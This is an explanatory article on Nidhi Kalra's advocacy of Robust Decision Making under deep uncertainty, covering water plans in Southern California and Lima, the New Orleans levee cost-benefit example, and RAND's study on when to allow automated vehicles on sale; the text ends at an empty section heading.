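# Nidhi Kalra on Robust Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty

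## What Robust Decision Making is and why Kalra argues for it

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method for choosing policies when nobody can confidently predict the conditions they will face. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of "futures," each a complete set of assumptions about the uncertain factors. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails and use those failures to improve it. Their goal is a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures even if it is the best choice in none of them. Planners have used RDM for water supply, flood protection, energy investment and terrorism insurance.

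Nidhi Kalra is one of the method's main advocates. She holds a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University and works at RAND, the American policy research organization. According to RAND's profile, *Nidhi Kalra*, she is a senior information scientist, a professor of policy analysis, and director of RAND's Pardee Center, which works on long-range global policy. In 2013 she was a senior decision scientist at the World Bank, where she helped launch its work on robust decisions. According to the World Bank's profile, *Nidhi Kalra*, she worked in the office of the Chief Economist of Sustainable Development. In 2018 she advised Kamala Harris, then a senator, on technology policy. Her applied work includes a test of Lima's water plan against 300 futures and a study of when to allow automated vehicles on the road.

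Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, two of the method's developers, date it to the early 1990s at RAND, where they were working separately on problems that included climate change and eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steven Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how an imperfect computer model could help someone prepare for the next war rather than the last one. With David Groves, the three set out RDM as a general method in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006). Kalra's contribution has been to apply the method and argue for it, most fully in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (2014), a World Bank paper she wrote with the economist Stéphane Hallegatte, Lempert and four others.

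### Deep uncertainty

The paper is about decisions under deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar line in 1921 between ignorance that people can reliably quantify and ignorance that they cannot. People can estimate the chance of a car crash from ample records of past crashes, but they cannot reliably quantify how a region's land will be used fifty years from now. Disagreement about values also counts as deep uncertainty. For example, two officials who share a climate forecast may still disagree about how much a lost wetland is worth.

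Kalra and her co-authors support their case with the poor record of forecasting. In the US Federal Reserve's survey, economists give a range each year that they are 90% sure will contain the next year's change in GDP. Between 1993 and 2010 the real figure fell outside the range in six years out of 18, when a well-judged range would have missed about two. Those forecasts looked only one year ahead, whereas a dam has to be useful for decades. Still, the survey mostly shows overconfidence, which economists could correct by widening their ranges. It is harder to know how much to widen a range when there is no track record, as with rainfall in a climate that nobody has yet observed. For Ghana, one climate model projected 20% more rain by the end of the century and another projected 30% less.

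### What a model is for when it cannot predict

A model of Ghana's reservoirs can be useful even if nobody can forecast the country's rainfall. RDM bases this view on Bankes's paper *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), which distinguishes two uses of models. One is to combine established knowledge to make predictions. The other, exploratory modeling, is to run a model under many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any single run as a forecast.

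He had developed the idea at more length a year earlier in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes 1992). It describes an imaginary combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs because its builders think every added detail makes it more accurate. The simulation fails, and work begins at once on its successor. In his view, the problem was that nobody can check a combat model by staging World War III several times, rather than the model's size. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also enormous, but they work because engineers can check them against experiments.

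A model can still be used to work out the consequences of assumptions. Each run shows what follows from one set of assumptions, and in a complicated system the result often surprises even the person who wrote them down. One plausible run in which a "safe" plan collapses refutes the claim that it cannot collapse. A conclusion that holds in every plausible version of the model deserves some trust, although no single version does. Ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst slightly varies a few inputs around a best estimate, is a weaker check because a complicated model's results can change abruptly, and a few small variations may miss the change. Bankes treats the range of outcomes as the main product of the work.

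He acknowledged that there are too many plausible models to run, so analysts must use judgment in choosing which to sample, and that the final product is an argument that has to stand on its own. A model can also only reveal failures that arise from mechanisms someone has put into it, so a reservoir model that leaves out dam breaks will not produce one, however many times analysts run it.

RDM applies this way of using models to a plan. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) lists RDM's other ingredients as decision analysis, scenarios, and assumption-based planning, a technique for finding the assumptions a plan depends on.

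### The four steps, in a Southern California water plan

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a research brief Kalra co-wrote, describes RDM as running the usual analysis backward, from a proposed plan to the futures that matter for it. Its main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in a part of Southern California where suburbs were replacing farms. In 2005 the agency wrote a long-range plan to raise groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but it left out climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency reexamine the plan.

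The first step is to structure the decision. Managers, the people affected and the analysts agree on what they are trying to achieve and what could get in the way, though not on how likely those obstacles are. RDM practitioners use a checklist called XLRM, which applies to this case roughly as follows.

| Letter | Meaning | In the Southern California study |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties | Future climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, the agency's success in meeting its own targets |
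| L | Policy levers | The 2005 plan, plus eight possible additions such as storing water from surplus years |
| R | Relationships (the model) | A computer simulation of the region's water supply |
| M | Metrics | The cost of carrying out the plan, plus the cost of any shortages |

In the second step, the analysts generate cases. Twenty-one climate models, scaled down to the region, projected from 0.1 to 2.1°C of warming and from 19% less winter rain and snow to 8% more. RAND tested the 2005 plan in 200 futures rather than favoring one model. These futures combined different climates with different economic conditions and different degrees of success in building what the plan called for.

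The agency then defined failure as a total cost at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed by that standard in 120 of the 200 futures. The futures sample a range of assumptions, and nobody had claimed that they were equally likely, so this result does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

A list of 120 bad futures is of little use to a water manager, so the third step, scenario discovery, looks for the few conditions that best describe where the plan fails. A common algorithm for this starts with all the cases and repeatedly shaves off a thin slice, say those with the highest rainfall, so that failures make up more and more of what remains. The result is a "box," for instance "rainfall down by more than this much, and imports dearer than that." Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, gives the measures of a good one:

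- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

He adds that the box must involve few enough conditions for people to understand it. These aims conflict. In *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a worked example from the manual for the open-source package EMA Workbench, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The algorithm finds a box of 45 runs that are all of interest, a density of 100%, but the box contains only 51% of the 89 and takes six conditions to describe. A looser box would contain more of the 89 but also some runs that are not of interest. Choosing between the two boxes is a judgment that depends on what the decision-makers want the box for.

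In Southern California, three of six uncertain factors together led to high costs: precipitation fell by 10% or more, the share of it that seeps into the region's aquifers fell by 3% or more, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency had expected. If any one of these is absent, the plan should do reasonably well.

In the fourth step, participants weigh the options against each other, and they often return to the first step with new ideas. RAND compared fixed 25-year plans with adaptive ones, in which the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it passed a set threshold. Such a threshold is a signpost, an observable condition that triggers the next step of an adaptive plan. Adding only these checks and corrections to the 2005 plan cut the number of futures in which it failed from 120 to about 30. Adopting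 every near-term improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was also the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with early investment in recycling and in storing surplus water, which failed in 25 futures. Most of the gain came from the commitment to keep checking, and it depends on the agency's willingness to act when the gap passes the threshold. Lempert and colleagues report that the process also built support for the plan among ratepayers who doubted climate change, because they could back it without changing their minds.

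### New Orleans and the trouble with agreeing on assumptions

Kalra and colleagues call the traditional approach an agree-on-assumptions process because people first settle the forecast or the probabilities, then choose the option that does best under them. They object to this order but accept net present value and other standard measures, which RDM studies also use. When the assumptions are deeply uncertain, they argue, everyone can see that the choice of assumptions will decide the outcome, so people fight for the ones that favor the project they already wanted.

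Their demonstration is a levee. After Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans had to decide whether to build defenses against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class. Suppose that the system costs $20 billion to build and operate. Its benefit is the flood damage it prevents, which the paper writes as a sum over the years of its life:

B = Σ pₙ × dₙ ÷ (1 + δ)ⁿ, for n = 0 to T

Here T is the lifetime of the system, pₙ is the chance that a category 5 hurricane hits the city in year n, put at 1 in 500, and dₙ is the damage it would do, put at $25 billion including loss of life. The discount rate δ reduces the value of benefits far in the future, and US rules call for calculations at both 7% and 3%. The paper reports benefits of $1.3 billion at 7% and $6 billion at 3%. At either rate, the levee appears to cost more than it is worth.

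With damages fixed at $25 billion, the sum comes to about $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion instead. The published figures follow only if damages grow by 3% a year along with the city's economy, so that dₙ = d₀ × (1 + 0.03)ⁿ. The paper's first formula leaves out this growth term, though it appears in a later one and in the study the example comes from, Hallegatte (2006), *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the New Orleans Flood Protection System*. The term matters a good deal because, at a 3% discount rate, growth and discounting cancel out. Every year of protection then adds the same $50 million, and $6 billion is the total for about 120 years. A levee that lasted 200 years would be worth $10 billion. Hallegatte pointed out that the lifetime becomes important when the two rates are close, but few readers who see only the final figure would guess that it depends on the levee's lifetime.

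Kalra and her co-authors then change two inputs, keeping both within the range of credible opinion. The first is the likelihood of such floods, which climate change and sinking land might make five times as high over the century. The second is the cost of the Katrina flood, which they put at $60 billion or more. Insurers' figures may understate that cost because they count only direct losses.

| Assumptions | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 3% |
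|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
| Floods become five times as likely | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| Damages revised upward as well | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |

At a 3% discount rate, the levee goes from clearly not worth building to clearly worth building. At 7%, its benefits never come near its $20 billion cost. The discount rate is therefore the largest single question in the calculation, and hurricane research cannot settle it because it is partly an ethical judgment about what people today owe people in the future. Side effects could double or halve the benefits again, since a levee may attract jobs or draw people to a place that later floods. With differing attitudes to risk and inequality included, the estimated benefits range from $0.6 billion to $140 billion.

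A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply, with some justification, that this is just thorough sensitivity analysis, which Hallegatte did in 2006 without any new process. The 2014 paper answers that sensitivity tests are usually late and narrow, and that although they may show that the levee is a gamble, they do not help anyone find a better option.

Analysts sometimes overlook the assumption that matters most. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues recount that RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs and found that this assumption and the likelihood of a very large attack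 mattered most. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the guarantee saved money, and Congress renewed it.

### Regret, and agreeing on the decision

Kalra and colleagues instead propose an agree-on-decisions process, in which participants test the options under everyone's assumptions before seeking agreement on what to do. RDM is one such process. Because it does not need a single ranking, it can also measure different goals separately. Lives saved can be reported as a number of lives, so nobody has to agree on the dollar value of a life before the work starts.

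The paper's example is an invented local government that must manage a forested river catchment to limit floods and supply farmers with water. Its four experts disagree about the future. Expert A thinks it will look like the past, B expects more rain and more demand for timber, C expects less rain and more demand for timber, and D expects less rain and pressure to plant trees. The government is considering three plans, and each gets a score between −4 and +4 in each expert's future.

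Plan 1 is the best of the three if A is right. If B is right, it scores −2, because heavy rain brings erosion and floods, while Plan 2 scores 3. The difference is Plan 1's regret in that future:

Regret = score of the best available plan − score of the chosen plan = 3 − (−2) = 5

Plans 2 and 3 have a regret of at most 1 in all four futures, and Plan 3 has the lower average regret, at 0.5. Experts who still disagree about the weather can see that either plan gives up at most one point even if their own forecast is exactly right, which makes it much easier to accept than someone else's forecast.

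A plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list, so adding a much better option raises the regret of all the others without changing how they perform. A low-regret choice also isn't always the wise one. The authors give the example of a farmer choosing between a crop that yields steadily in any weather and one that yields more in normal years but fails in the rest. It makes sense to give up some yield for robustness when a failure would be ruinous, but a farmer with good insurance or savings may do better to plant the second crop and accept the bad years.

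### Can one not always assign probabilities?

Many decision theorists would say that there is a simpler method than Robust Decision Making. People who lack data still have beliefs, which they can express as probabilities and use to compute the expected benefit of each option, then choose the option with the highest. Kalra and colleagues accept that this is sometimes possible, and they write out the formula for New Orleans with a one-third chance that the hurricane risk stays the same and a two-thirds chance that it rises fivefold.

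At a 3% discount rate and the original damages, those odds give one-third of $6 billion plus two-thirds of $23 billion, or about $17 billion, which is too low for the levee to pass. If the chance of the worse climate is five-sixths instead of two-thirds, the figure rises above $20 billion and the levee passes. Kalra and her co-authors object that there is no sound way to choose between such probabilities. A changed climate has no past record from which to calculate them. The spread among climate models cannot replace that record, because the models share flaws and may all be wrong in the same direction. Similarly, Hallegatte had declined to attach probabilities to his assumptions because too little was known about the consequences of disasters.

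They add that expected values can depend on the rarest outcomes, which people know least about. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of extreme climate damage falls slowly enough as the damage grows, the best policy under a cost-benefit analysis is to end all greenhouse gas emissions immediately. A small change in the assumed shape of the probability curve at its extreme end, where there are no data, can change which policy is best.

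This is a good argument against starting from one set of probabilities, but choosing a plan still involves judgments about likelihood. Plan 3's average regret of 0.5 is calculated by treating the four experts' futures as equally likely, which the authors call defensible when nothing else is known. Anyone who rejects Plan 1 has also made a judgment about likelihood, whether or not they say so. If only A's and B's futures were possible, Plan 1 would gain at most one point over Plan 2 in A's future and lose five in B's, so it would make sense only to someone who thought A's future at least five times as likely as B's.

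But that question is easier than the one the experts began with. People only have to say whether the odds of a wetter climate are above or below five to one, and they may still agree on that when they disagree about the exact probability. The 2014 paper describes a study of how to regulate the outflow from Lake Superior that followed this order, using a method related to RDM. The analysts first found the climates in which each set of rules would produce unacceptable lake levels, and then asked how plausible those climates were. They expressed plausibility as a range, drawn from climate models, historical records and expert opinion, and board members could give more weight to the sources they trusted. Two sets of rules kept lake levels acceptable over a very wide range of climates, but even these failed in some that were quite plausible, so the board recommended a program to keep monitoring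 the lakes and adjust the rules later.

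## Lima's water plan tested against 300 futures

Lima gets about 6 millimeters of rain a year. Most of the water for its nearly 10 million people comes down from the Andes in the Rimac River, and two-thirds of the glaciers that fed the river's headwaters have disappeared. In 2013 the city's water utility, SEDAPAL, drew up a Master Plan of twelve projects (reservoirs, tunnels, treatment plants and desalination plants) to meet a 30% rise in demand by 2040. It was also considering two more, and all 14 together would cost about $2.7 billion.

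SEDAPAL had forecast demand from recent trends and assumed the rivers would flow as they had in the past. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (2015), Kalra, Groves and colleagues tested the plan without relying on either assumption. They worked on the study from December 2013 to March 2015, and SEDAPAL's engineers joined them by phone every week.

SEDAPAL's way of planning was normal for the time. Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014), in *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, reviewed ten energy and transport projects that the World Bank approved between 2002 and 2011. The project documents often named several options but gave detailed figures only for the one that staff already preferred. Eight of the ten mentioned population growth and nine mentioned social and economic change, but six included no such outside factors in the economic analysis. When analysts tested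 an assumption, they often varied it by only 20%. All ten documents named delay as a key risk, but only two included it in the calculations.

Bonzanigo and Kalra acknowledge that ten projects are too few for statistics, and they were also making a case for RDM. But the bank's Independent Evaluation Group had complained in 2010 that staff used economic analysis to justify investments they had already chosen.

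### Setting up the test

The policy levers in the Lima study were the 14 projects and the budget, and the metrics were cost and reliability. SEDAPAL defined reliability as meeting 90% of the city's demand 90% of the time, measured monthly. To relate the levers to the metrics, the team built SEDAPAL's first computer model of its whole supply system. Until then the utility had ranked projects mainly on expert judgment.

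The team varied three uncertainties. The first was water demand in 2040, which ranged from 730 to 1,790 million cubic meters a year. The analysts calculated the low end by multiplying their lowest projections of population and use per person, and the high end by multiplying their highest. Demand at the time was 855 million, and SEDAPAL forecast 1,125 million for 2040.

The second was streamflow, which the team changed by between −60% and +90%. This was the range of changes in monthly rainfall that 15 climate models projected under three emissions scenarios. The team had no model of how rain becomes river flow in these basins, so it assumed that flow changes by the same percentage as rain. It then applied the changes to 45 years of monthly river records.

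The third was whether SEDAPAL could build three projects it considered difficult. It lacked full authority over two, the Cañete water transfer and the Chosica treatment plant with its enlarged Graton tunnel. The Pun Run reservoir was controversial because it would bring water through a tunnel from the Amazon side of the Andes. In each future, SEDAPAL can build either all three projects or none.

Each run of the model took five minutes, so the team could not try every combination. Even ten levels each of demand, wet-season flow and dry-season flow would have meant 1,000 runs, or more than 80 hours of computing, for a single set of projects. The team instead used Latin hypercube sampling. They divided each factor's range into 300 equal slices, one for each future, then combined the slices at random so that each was used exactly once. With two factors and four futures, the sample would look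 like a four-by-four grid with one mark in each row and column. This method covers each range evenly, while ordinary random draws can bunch together and leave gaps. Running each future with and without the difficult projects gave 600 cases.

### What the futures showed

The existing system only just met the target, supplying 90.4% of demand 90% of the time. Without new projects, it fails in 2040 whenever demand exceeds about 920 million cubic meters, no matter how much water the rivers carry. If flows fall, it may fail even when demand is lower than today's.

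The 14 projects can be combined in more than 16,000 ways. The team first ran each project alone in every future. For each future, a program then picked the combination that would deliver the most water within 50%, 75% or 100% of the full budget. Finally, the team ran the combinations picked most often through the full model, because projects can take water from each other. The Autisha reservoir, for example, draws on the same river as the Atarjea treatment plant, and in dry futures it leaves the city with less water.

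| What SEDAPAL builds | Cost | When it meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | Demand below about 920 million cubic meters, or lower still if flows fall |
| Six projects, including Cañete and Chosica | $1.24 billion | Demand near the forecast, with flows at least as high as in the past |
| Ten projects | $1.83 billion | The same futures, plus a few with higher demand or lower flows |
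| Everything it can build together | $2.48 billion | No more futures than with ten projects |
| Six projects, without Cañete and Chosica | $1.24 billion | Demand below the forecast, unless flows rise a great deal |

The full budget is $2.48 billion rather than $2.7 billion because two of the projects would supply the same treatment plant, so SEDAPAL could build only one of them. In many futures, no portfolio would supply enough water. If demand is far above the forecast, or slightly above it while the rivers carry much less water, SEDAPAL would have to reduce demand or find water some other way.

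Kalra and colleagues estimate that choosing ten projects would save 25%, or more than $600 million. Nearly all of that comes from postponing two projects in the north until after 2040: the Ventanilla desalination plant ($400 million) and the San Antonio reservoir ($230 million). The ten projects include both additions to the original Master Plan. Compared with the original plan alone, the saving is about 13%, because SEDAPAL could have built eleven of that plan's twelve projects together for about $2.1 billion. Those eleven would not have included the Cañete transfer, which supplies more water to central Lima than any other project.

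The citywide target can also hide local shortages. The first six-project portfolio adds no water for northern Lima and Callao, where the share of demand that SEDAPAL can meet falls significantly. These districts account for 7% of the city's demand, so SEDAPAL could in principle reach its 90% target while sending them no water.

### From three projects to a decision tree

Because SEDAPAL could not predict demand, streamflow or the fate of the difficult projects, the team looked for projects that belonged to every portfolio SEDAPAL might need. It found three: the Atarjea expansion ($1.6 million), a treatment plant on the Lurin River ($25 million), and the Pomacocha reservoir with an expansion of the Huachipa treatment plant ($767 million). Kalra and colleagues called these "no-regret" investments and advised SEDAPAL to start on all three at once, for $794 million.

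What comes next depends on signposts. The first is whether SEDAPAL can build Cañete and Chosica. If it can, it adds them and the Casacancha reservoir, which completes the first six-project portfolio. In the longer term it checks demand and streamflow:

- If both are favorable, it stops there.
- If demand is somewhat higher or flows somewhat lower, it builds four more projects: a reservoir and a groundwater scheme on the Chancay River, the Jacaybamba reservoir and a desalination plant in the south.
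- If conditions are worse than that, it builds the same four and also turns to measures outside the plan, such as reducing losses and reusing wastewater.

If Cañete and Chosica prove impossible, SEDAPAL builds the two Chancay projects and the southern desalination plant instead. After that, spending more on the remaining projects meets the target in only one more of the 300 futures, so if demand outgrows supply, the utility should go straight to other measures. Every branch of the plan defers the Autisha, Pun Run, San Antonio and Ventanilla projects until after 2040.

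The team had planned to use RDM alone but added parts of two other methods partway through. Lima's rivers had no detailed climate projections, so the team borrowed from Decision Scaling, which planners had used on the Great Lakes and the Niger. Decision Scaling varies the climate systematically to find the thresholds at which a different strategy becomes better. This let the team adjust the historical river records directly instead of waiting for better projections. The tree came from Adaptive Pathways, which Dutch researchers had applied to flood control. Adaptive Pathways maps alternative sequences of decisions and the conditions for switching between them. The earlier RDM study in Southern California had only a simple version of this. Kalra and colleagues concluded that clients should not specify the method in a contract until the analysts have met the people who face the decision.

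"No-regret" is too strong a term for the first three projects. In some futures with demand below 920 million cubic meters, the existing system alone meets the target, and SEDAPAL would have spent $794 million on capacity it did not need. The team also did not compare the projects with saving water, which it thought might be cheaper in some cases. The tree has no dates, and some of the projects could take decades to complete, so a signpost may come too late to be useful. The team recommended a further study of when SEDAPAL would have to begin each project.

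### Does counting futures assign probabilities?

If one plan succeeds in 200 of 300 futures and another in 150, anyone who prefers the first for that reason is treating the futures as equally likely. These counts also depend on the ranges the analysts chose.

Lima's demand range shows how much this can matter. The team had four sources for population and water use, but the top of the range comes from only one, a study by the German development agency GIZ that projected 17.3 million people, each using 102 cubic meters a year. The highest combination from the other three sources is 1,120 million cubic meters. Because the sampling spreads futures evenly, about 190 of the 300 have demand above that level. Without the GIZ study, the sample would not include those futures, and every portfolio would appear much more successful.

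Kalra and colleagues admit that the number 300 was arbitrary and that 250 or 500 might have worked as well. They argue that 300 futures were enough to find the boundary between success and failure, and that they could have added runs wherever it was unclear. This answers doubts about the size of the sample but not about its ranges. For the ranges, they explain that they kept demand broad to find the plan's limits. That is a better defense, because the threshold stays at 920 million cubic meters whether the range ends at 1,120 million or 1,790 million, and only the share of failures changes.

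Bonzanigo and Kalra make a similar reply about a coal plant in Turkey that the World Bank had agreed in 2006 to help rehabilitate. The original analysis had concluded that rehabilitation was the cheapest option "under any scenario." They found it was cheapest in 269 of their 500 futures, but they decline to treat that as a 54% probability. They sample evenly to include everyone's assumptions and, as in the Lake Superior study, leave judgments about likelihood until afterward.

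They show how this works by comparing rehabilitation of the old plant with construction of a new gas plant. The rehabilitated plant mostly missed the required 12% return when electricity sold for less than 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and its coal cost more than $6.30 a ton. The gas plant mostly missed it when electricity sold for less than 7.3 cents and gas was expensive. In 2009 the Turkish government guaranteed a minimum price of 6.8 cents for ten years. That made the rehabilitated plant's failure much less plausible but left the gas plant's failure possible, regardless of how many futures fell into each group.

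The main choice in Lima also does not depend on counting futures. Of the five candidate portfolios at 75% of the budget, one met the target in every future in which any of them did, so it would be the most reliable of the five under any set of probabilities. The team did use counting earlier, to decide which portfolios to run through the full model. To save computing time, it kept only the portfolios picked most often, enough to cover at least 90% of the futures, so one suited to an unusual future could have been dropped.

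In a later study, *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), Groves, Bonzanigo and colleagues relied more heavily on counting cases. They scored each strategy by the percentage of cases in which the average shortage stayed within 2 cubic meters per second. The best long-term strategy scored 58%. They add that this is less worrying than it may seem because the other 42% of cases involve more extreme droughts. But that reassurance depends on a judgment about how likely those droughts are. The score also depends on a judgment about likelihood, because a sample with a larger share of mild droughts would have given the same strategy a higher percentage.

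### What SEDAPAL did next

Peru's regulators approved the Master Plan in mid-2015. Kalra and colleagues say their study helped SEDAPAL win support from regulators and budget agencies, and turned the utility's attention toward managing demand. These are the team's own claims, and one co-author worked for SEDAPAL.

By 2019 SEDAPAL had set priorities based partly on the study, according to Groves and colleagues. The first phase included the Atarjea expansion, the Graton tunnel, the Casacancha and Jacaybamba reservoirs, and Autisha, which the 2015 study had put off until after 2040. The Pomacocha and Huachipa project went into the second phase, and work on it had not begun. It made up $767 million of the $794 million that SEDAPAL was supposed to start spending at once. SEDAPAL still had to establish whether the water would be available given other users' claims, and how the project would affect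 the environment and people in the area the water came from.

Pomacocha, like Pun Run, lies on the Amazon side of the Andes and needs a tunnel to bring its water to Lima. In 2015 SEDAPAL classed Pun Run as difficult partly for that reason, but it put Pomacocha among the eleven easier projects. So none of the 600 cases covered what to do if SEDAPAL could not build Pomacocha. The advice to start on it "regardless of project feasibility" was sound only if SEDAPAL had classed it correctly.

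In 2025 Peru's investment agency, ProInversión, planned to invite bids for a second Huachipa plant and its pipelines, at an estimated $476 million. The works listed in InfraPPP World's *PROINVERSIÓN to call a public tender to provide drinking water* do not include the Pomacocha reservoir. In August 2026, García Olano (2026) reported in *Ahora megaproyecto para traer más agua para Lima recién se adjudicaría* that the agency had still not awarded the wider scheme and expected to do so in Peru's summer of 2027. The scheme now includes fewer works than at its launch twelve years earlier but would cost more.

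The Lima study kept construction costs fixed. A year before it appeared, Bonzanigo and Kalra had cited research showing that planners underestimate capital costs by 28% on average, and had allowed for overruns of 50% in their analysis of a Turkish project. A legal dispute with a private company that held a concession to run the plant stopped that project, and even this wider test had not covered such a dispute.

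ProInversión is also promoting a privately financed desalination plant at Ancón, which would serve more than 570,000 people in the north, according to InfraPPP World's *Lima Norte to Get Its First Seawater Desalination Plant*. The 2015 study examined a different desalination plant in the north, at Ventanilla, and concluded that it would not be needed before 2040 if SEDAPAL built three cheaper projects in the area.

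*Informe de Sedapal alerta deterioro crítico en La Atarjea* (Giner Vásquez, 2026) describes a SEDAPAL report that warns of advanced corrosion at the existing Atarjea plant and says an earthquake could endanger the water supply of 40% of Lima and Callao. Administrative and financial problems have stalled the repairs. In 2014, Bonzanigo and Kalra criticized World Bank analysts for assuming that maintenance would go as planned, but the Lima study also left poor maintenance out of its uncertainties.

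## When to allow automated vehicles on the road

Regulators would like to know how safe automated vehicles are before they let people buy them, but finding out by test-driving would take too long. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. That would take 100 test cars running day and night about 12.5 years. If the cars did sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

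Waiting also does harm, because human drivers keep crashing in the meantime. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) used RDM to estimate how much harm a long wait would do, comparing three policies. One allows automated vehicles on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The others hold them back until they are 75% or 90% safer, which some people might consider nearly perfect.

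RAND paid for the study with donations and its own income. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) discloses in a note that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

### From adoption to deaths

The study used a simple model, which Kalra and Groves (2017) document in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The model estimates yearly deaths in a future with automated vehicles and in the same future without them. Users supply the assumptions for the first four steps, and the model does the arithmetic in the fifth.

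1. Automated vehicles go on sale in a chosen year, then spread at a chosen speed up to a chosen share of all driving.
2. Total driving grows at some rate even without them. Automated vehicles may raise it further by making travel easier.
3. The vehicles start out safer than human drivers by a given percentage. Ordinary cars may also become safer over the years.
4. Automated vehicles improve at a given pace. Cars already on the road may or may not receive the improvements as upgrades.
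5. The model multiplies miles by death rates for each year.

In outline, the last step is:

Deaths = (human-driven miles × deaths per human-driven mile) + (automated miles × deaths per automated mile)

If automated vehicles do 10% of all driving and are 10% safer, deaths fall by only 1%, or about 370 a year at the 2016 level. If they do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer, deaths fall by 72%, or nearly 27,000 a year. But a car that is 10% safer per mile and travels 15% farther causes slightly more deaths than the car it replaces.

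### Ten percent safer or nearly perfect

Kalra and Groves ran the model in 500 futures. In the short term, releasing the vehicles when they were 10% safer saved more lives than waiting "in nearly all conditions" (report quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, 2017). Releasing them earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

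In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any of the 500 futures. The totals were comparable at best, and in some futures waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release therefore had no long-term regret compared with the other two policies, regardless of how the futures are weighted. The result does depend on which futures the study included.

RAND published one comparison in detail. It assumes that Americans' demand for travel keeps growing.

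| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Buyers take up the later, safer cars more quickly, but waiting still costs 520,000 lives.

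A rough calculation shows why early release saves more lives than waiting. If deaths without automated vehicles stay at 37,000 a year and both adoption and safety rise linearly, early release saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 400,000. Both figures are lower than RAND's because they leave out the growth in travel, but the ratio between them is almost the same. Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most are saved decades later, because automated vehicles already do much of the driving by the time they are very safe.

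### Could waiting save more lives?

Kalra and Groves argue that wide deployment makes the cars improve faster, because the software learns from driving in varied conditions and a few test fleets accumulate miles slowly. But the model does not calculate how much the cars learn per mile. Users enter the pace of improvement themselves, so the link between deployment and learning is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

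The ranking depends less on this link than one might expect. In the rough calculation, if the cars became 90% safer by 2035 without anyone buying one, and sales began then, waiting would save about 530,000 lives, far fewer than the 780,000 saved by early release. Waiting would match early release only if nearly perfect cars were ready by about 2026 and buyers also adopted them faster. *The Enemy of Good* also finds that waiting saves about as many lives if safety improves rapidly without wide deployment, a condition Kalra and Groves consider implausible.

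The model can also include a stall in progress, which usually makes waiting look worse. If the technology never got beyond 50% safer, a rule requiring 75% would keep it off the road forever. Early release would do badly if the first automated cars stayed 10% safer than today's drivers while ordinary cars, with better automatic braking, became 20% safer. Each mile in one of those early cars would then be riskier than a mile in an ordinary car.

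A more serious gap is that none of the model's listed inputs represents a public backlash. A user could imitate one by slowing adoption, but would have to decide beforehand which policy provokes it and how severe it is. Kalra had said a year earlier, in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), that early release might speed up improvement, or an inevitable crash might cause enough anger to stop the industry. When the study came out, she told RAND that such a halt could lead to the greatest loss of life of all.

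In the published example, early release saves 1.1 million lives and waiting saves about 580,000. Suppose that early release might cause a backlash that ends the industry almost at once, so that it saves nobody, while waiting carries no such risk. Early release still saves more lives on average if the chance of that backlash is below about 47%, because 53% of 1.1 million is roughly 580,000. A backlash that only halted the industry temporarily would have to be even more likely for waiting to save more lives.

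Kalra and Groves conclude that the lowest threshold, 10%, may be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that "a middle ground" may save the most lives. This conclusion rests on a judgment about public tolerance, since 10% did best in the model runs. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, provides some support for that judgment. It describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, whose answers implied that automated vehicles become tolerable when they are 75–80% safer than human drivers. But the survey gave respondents death rates about a quarter of the real US ones, and their answers may not predict how they would react to a crash.

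### Whose lives, and safer than which driver?

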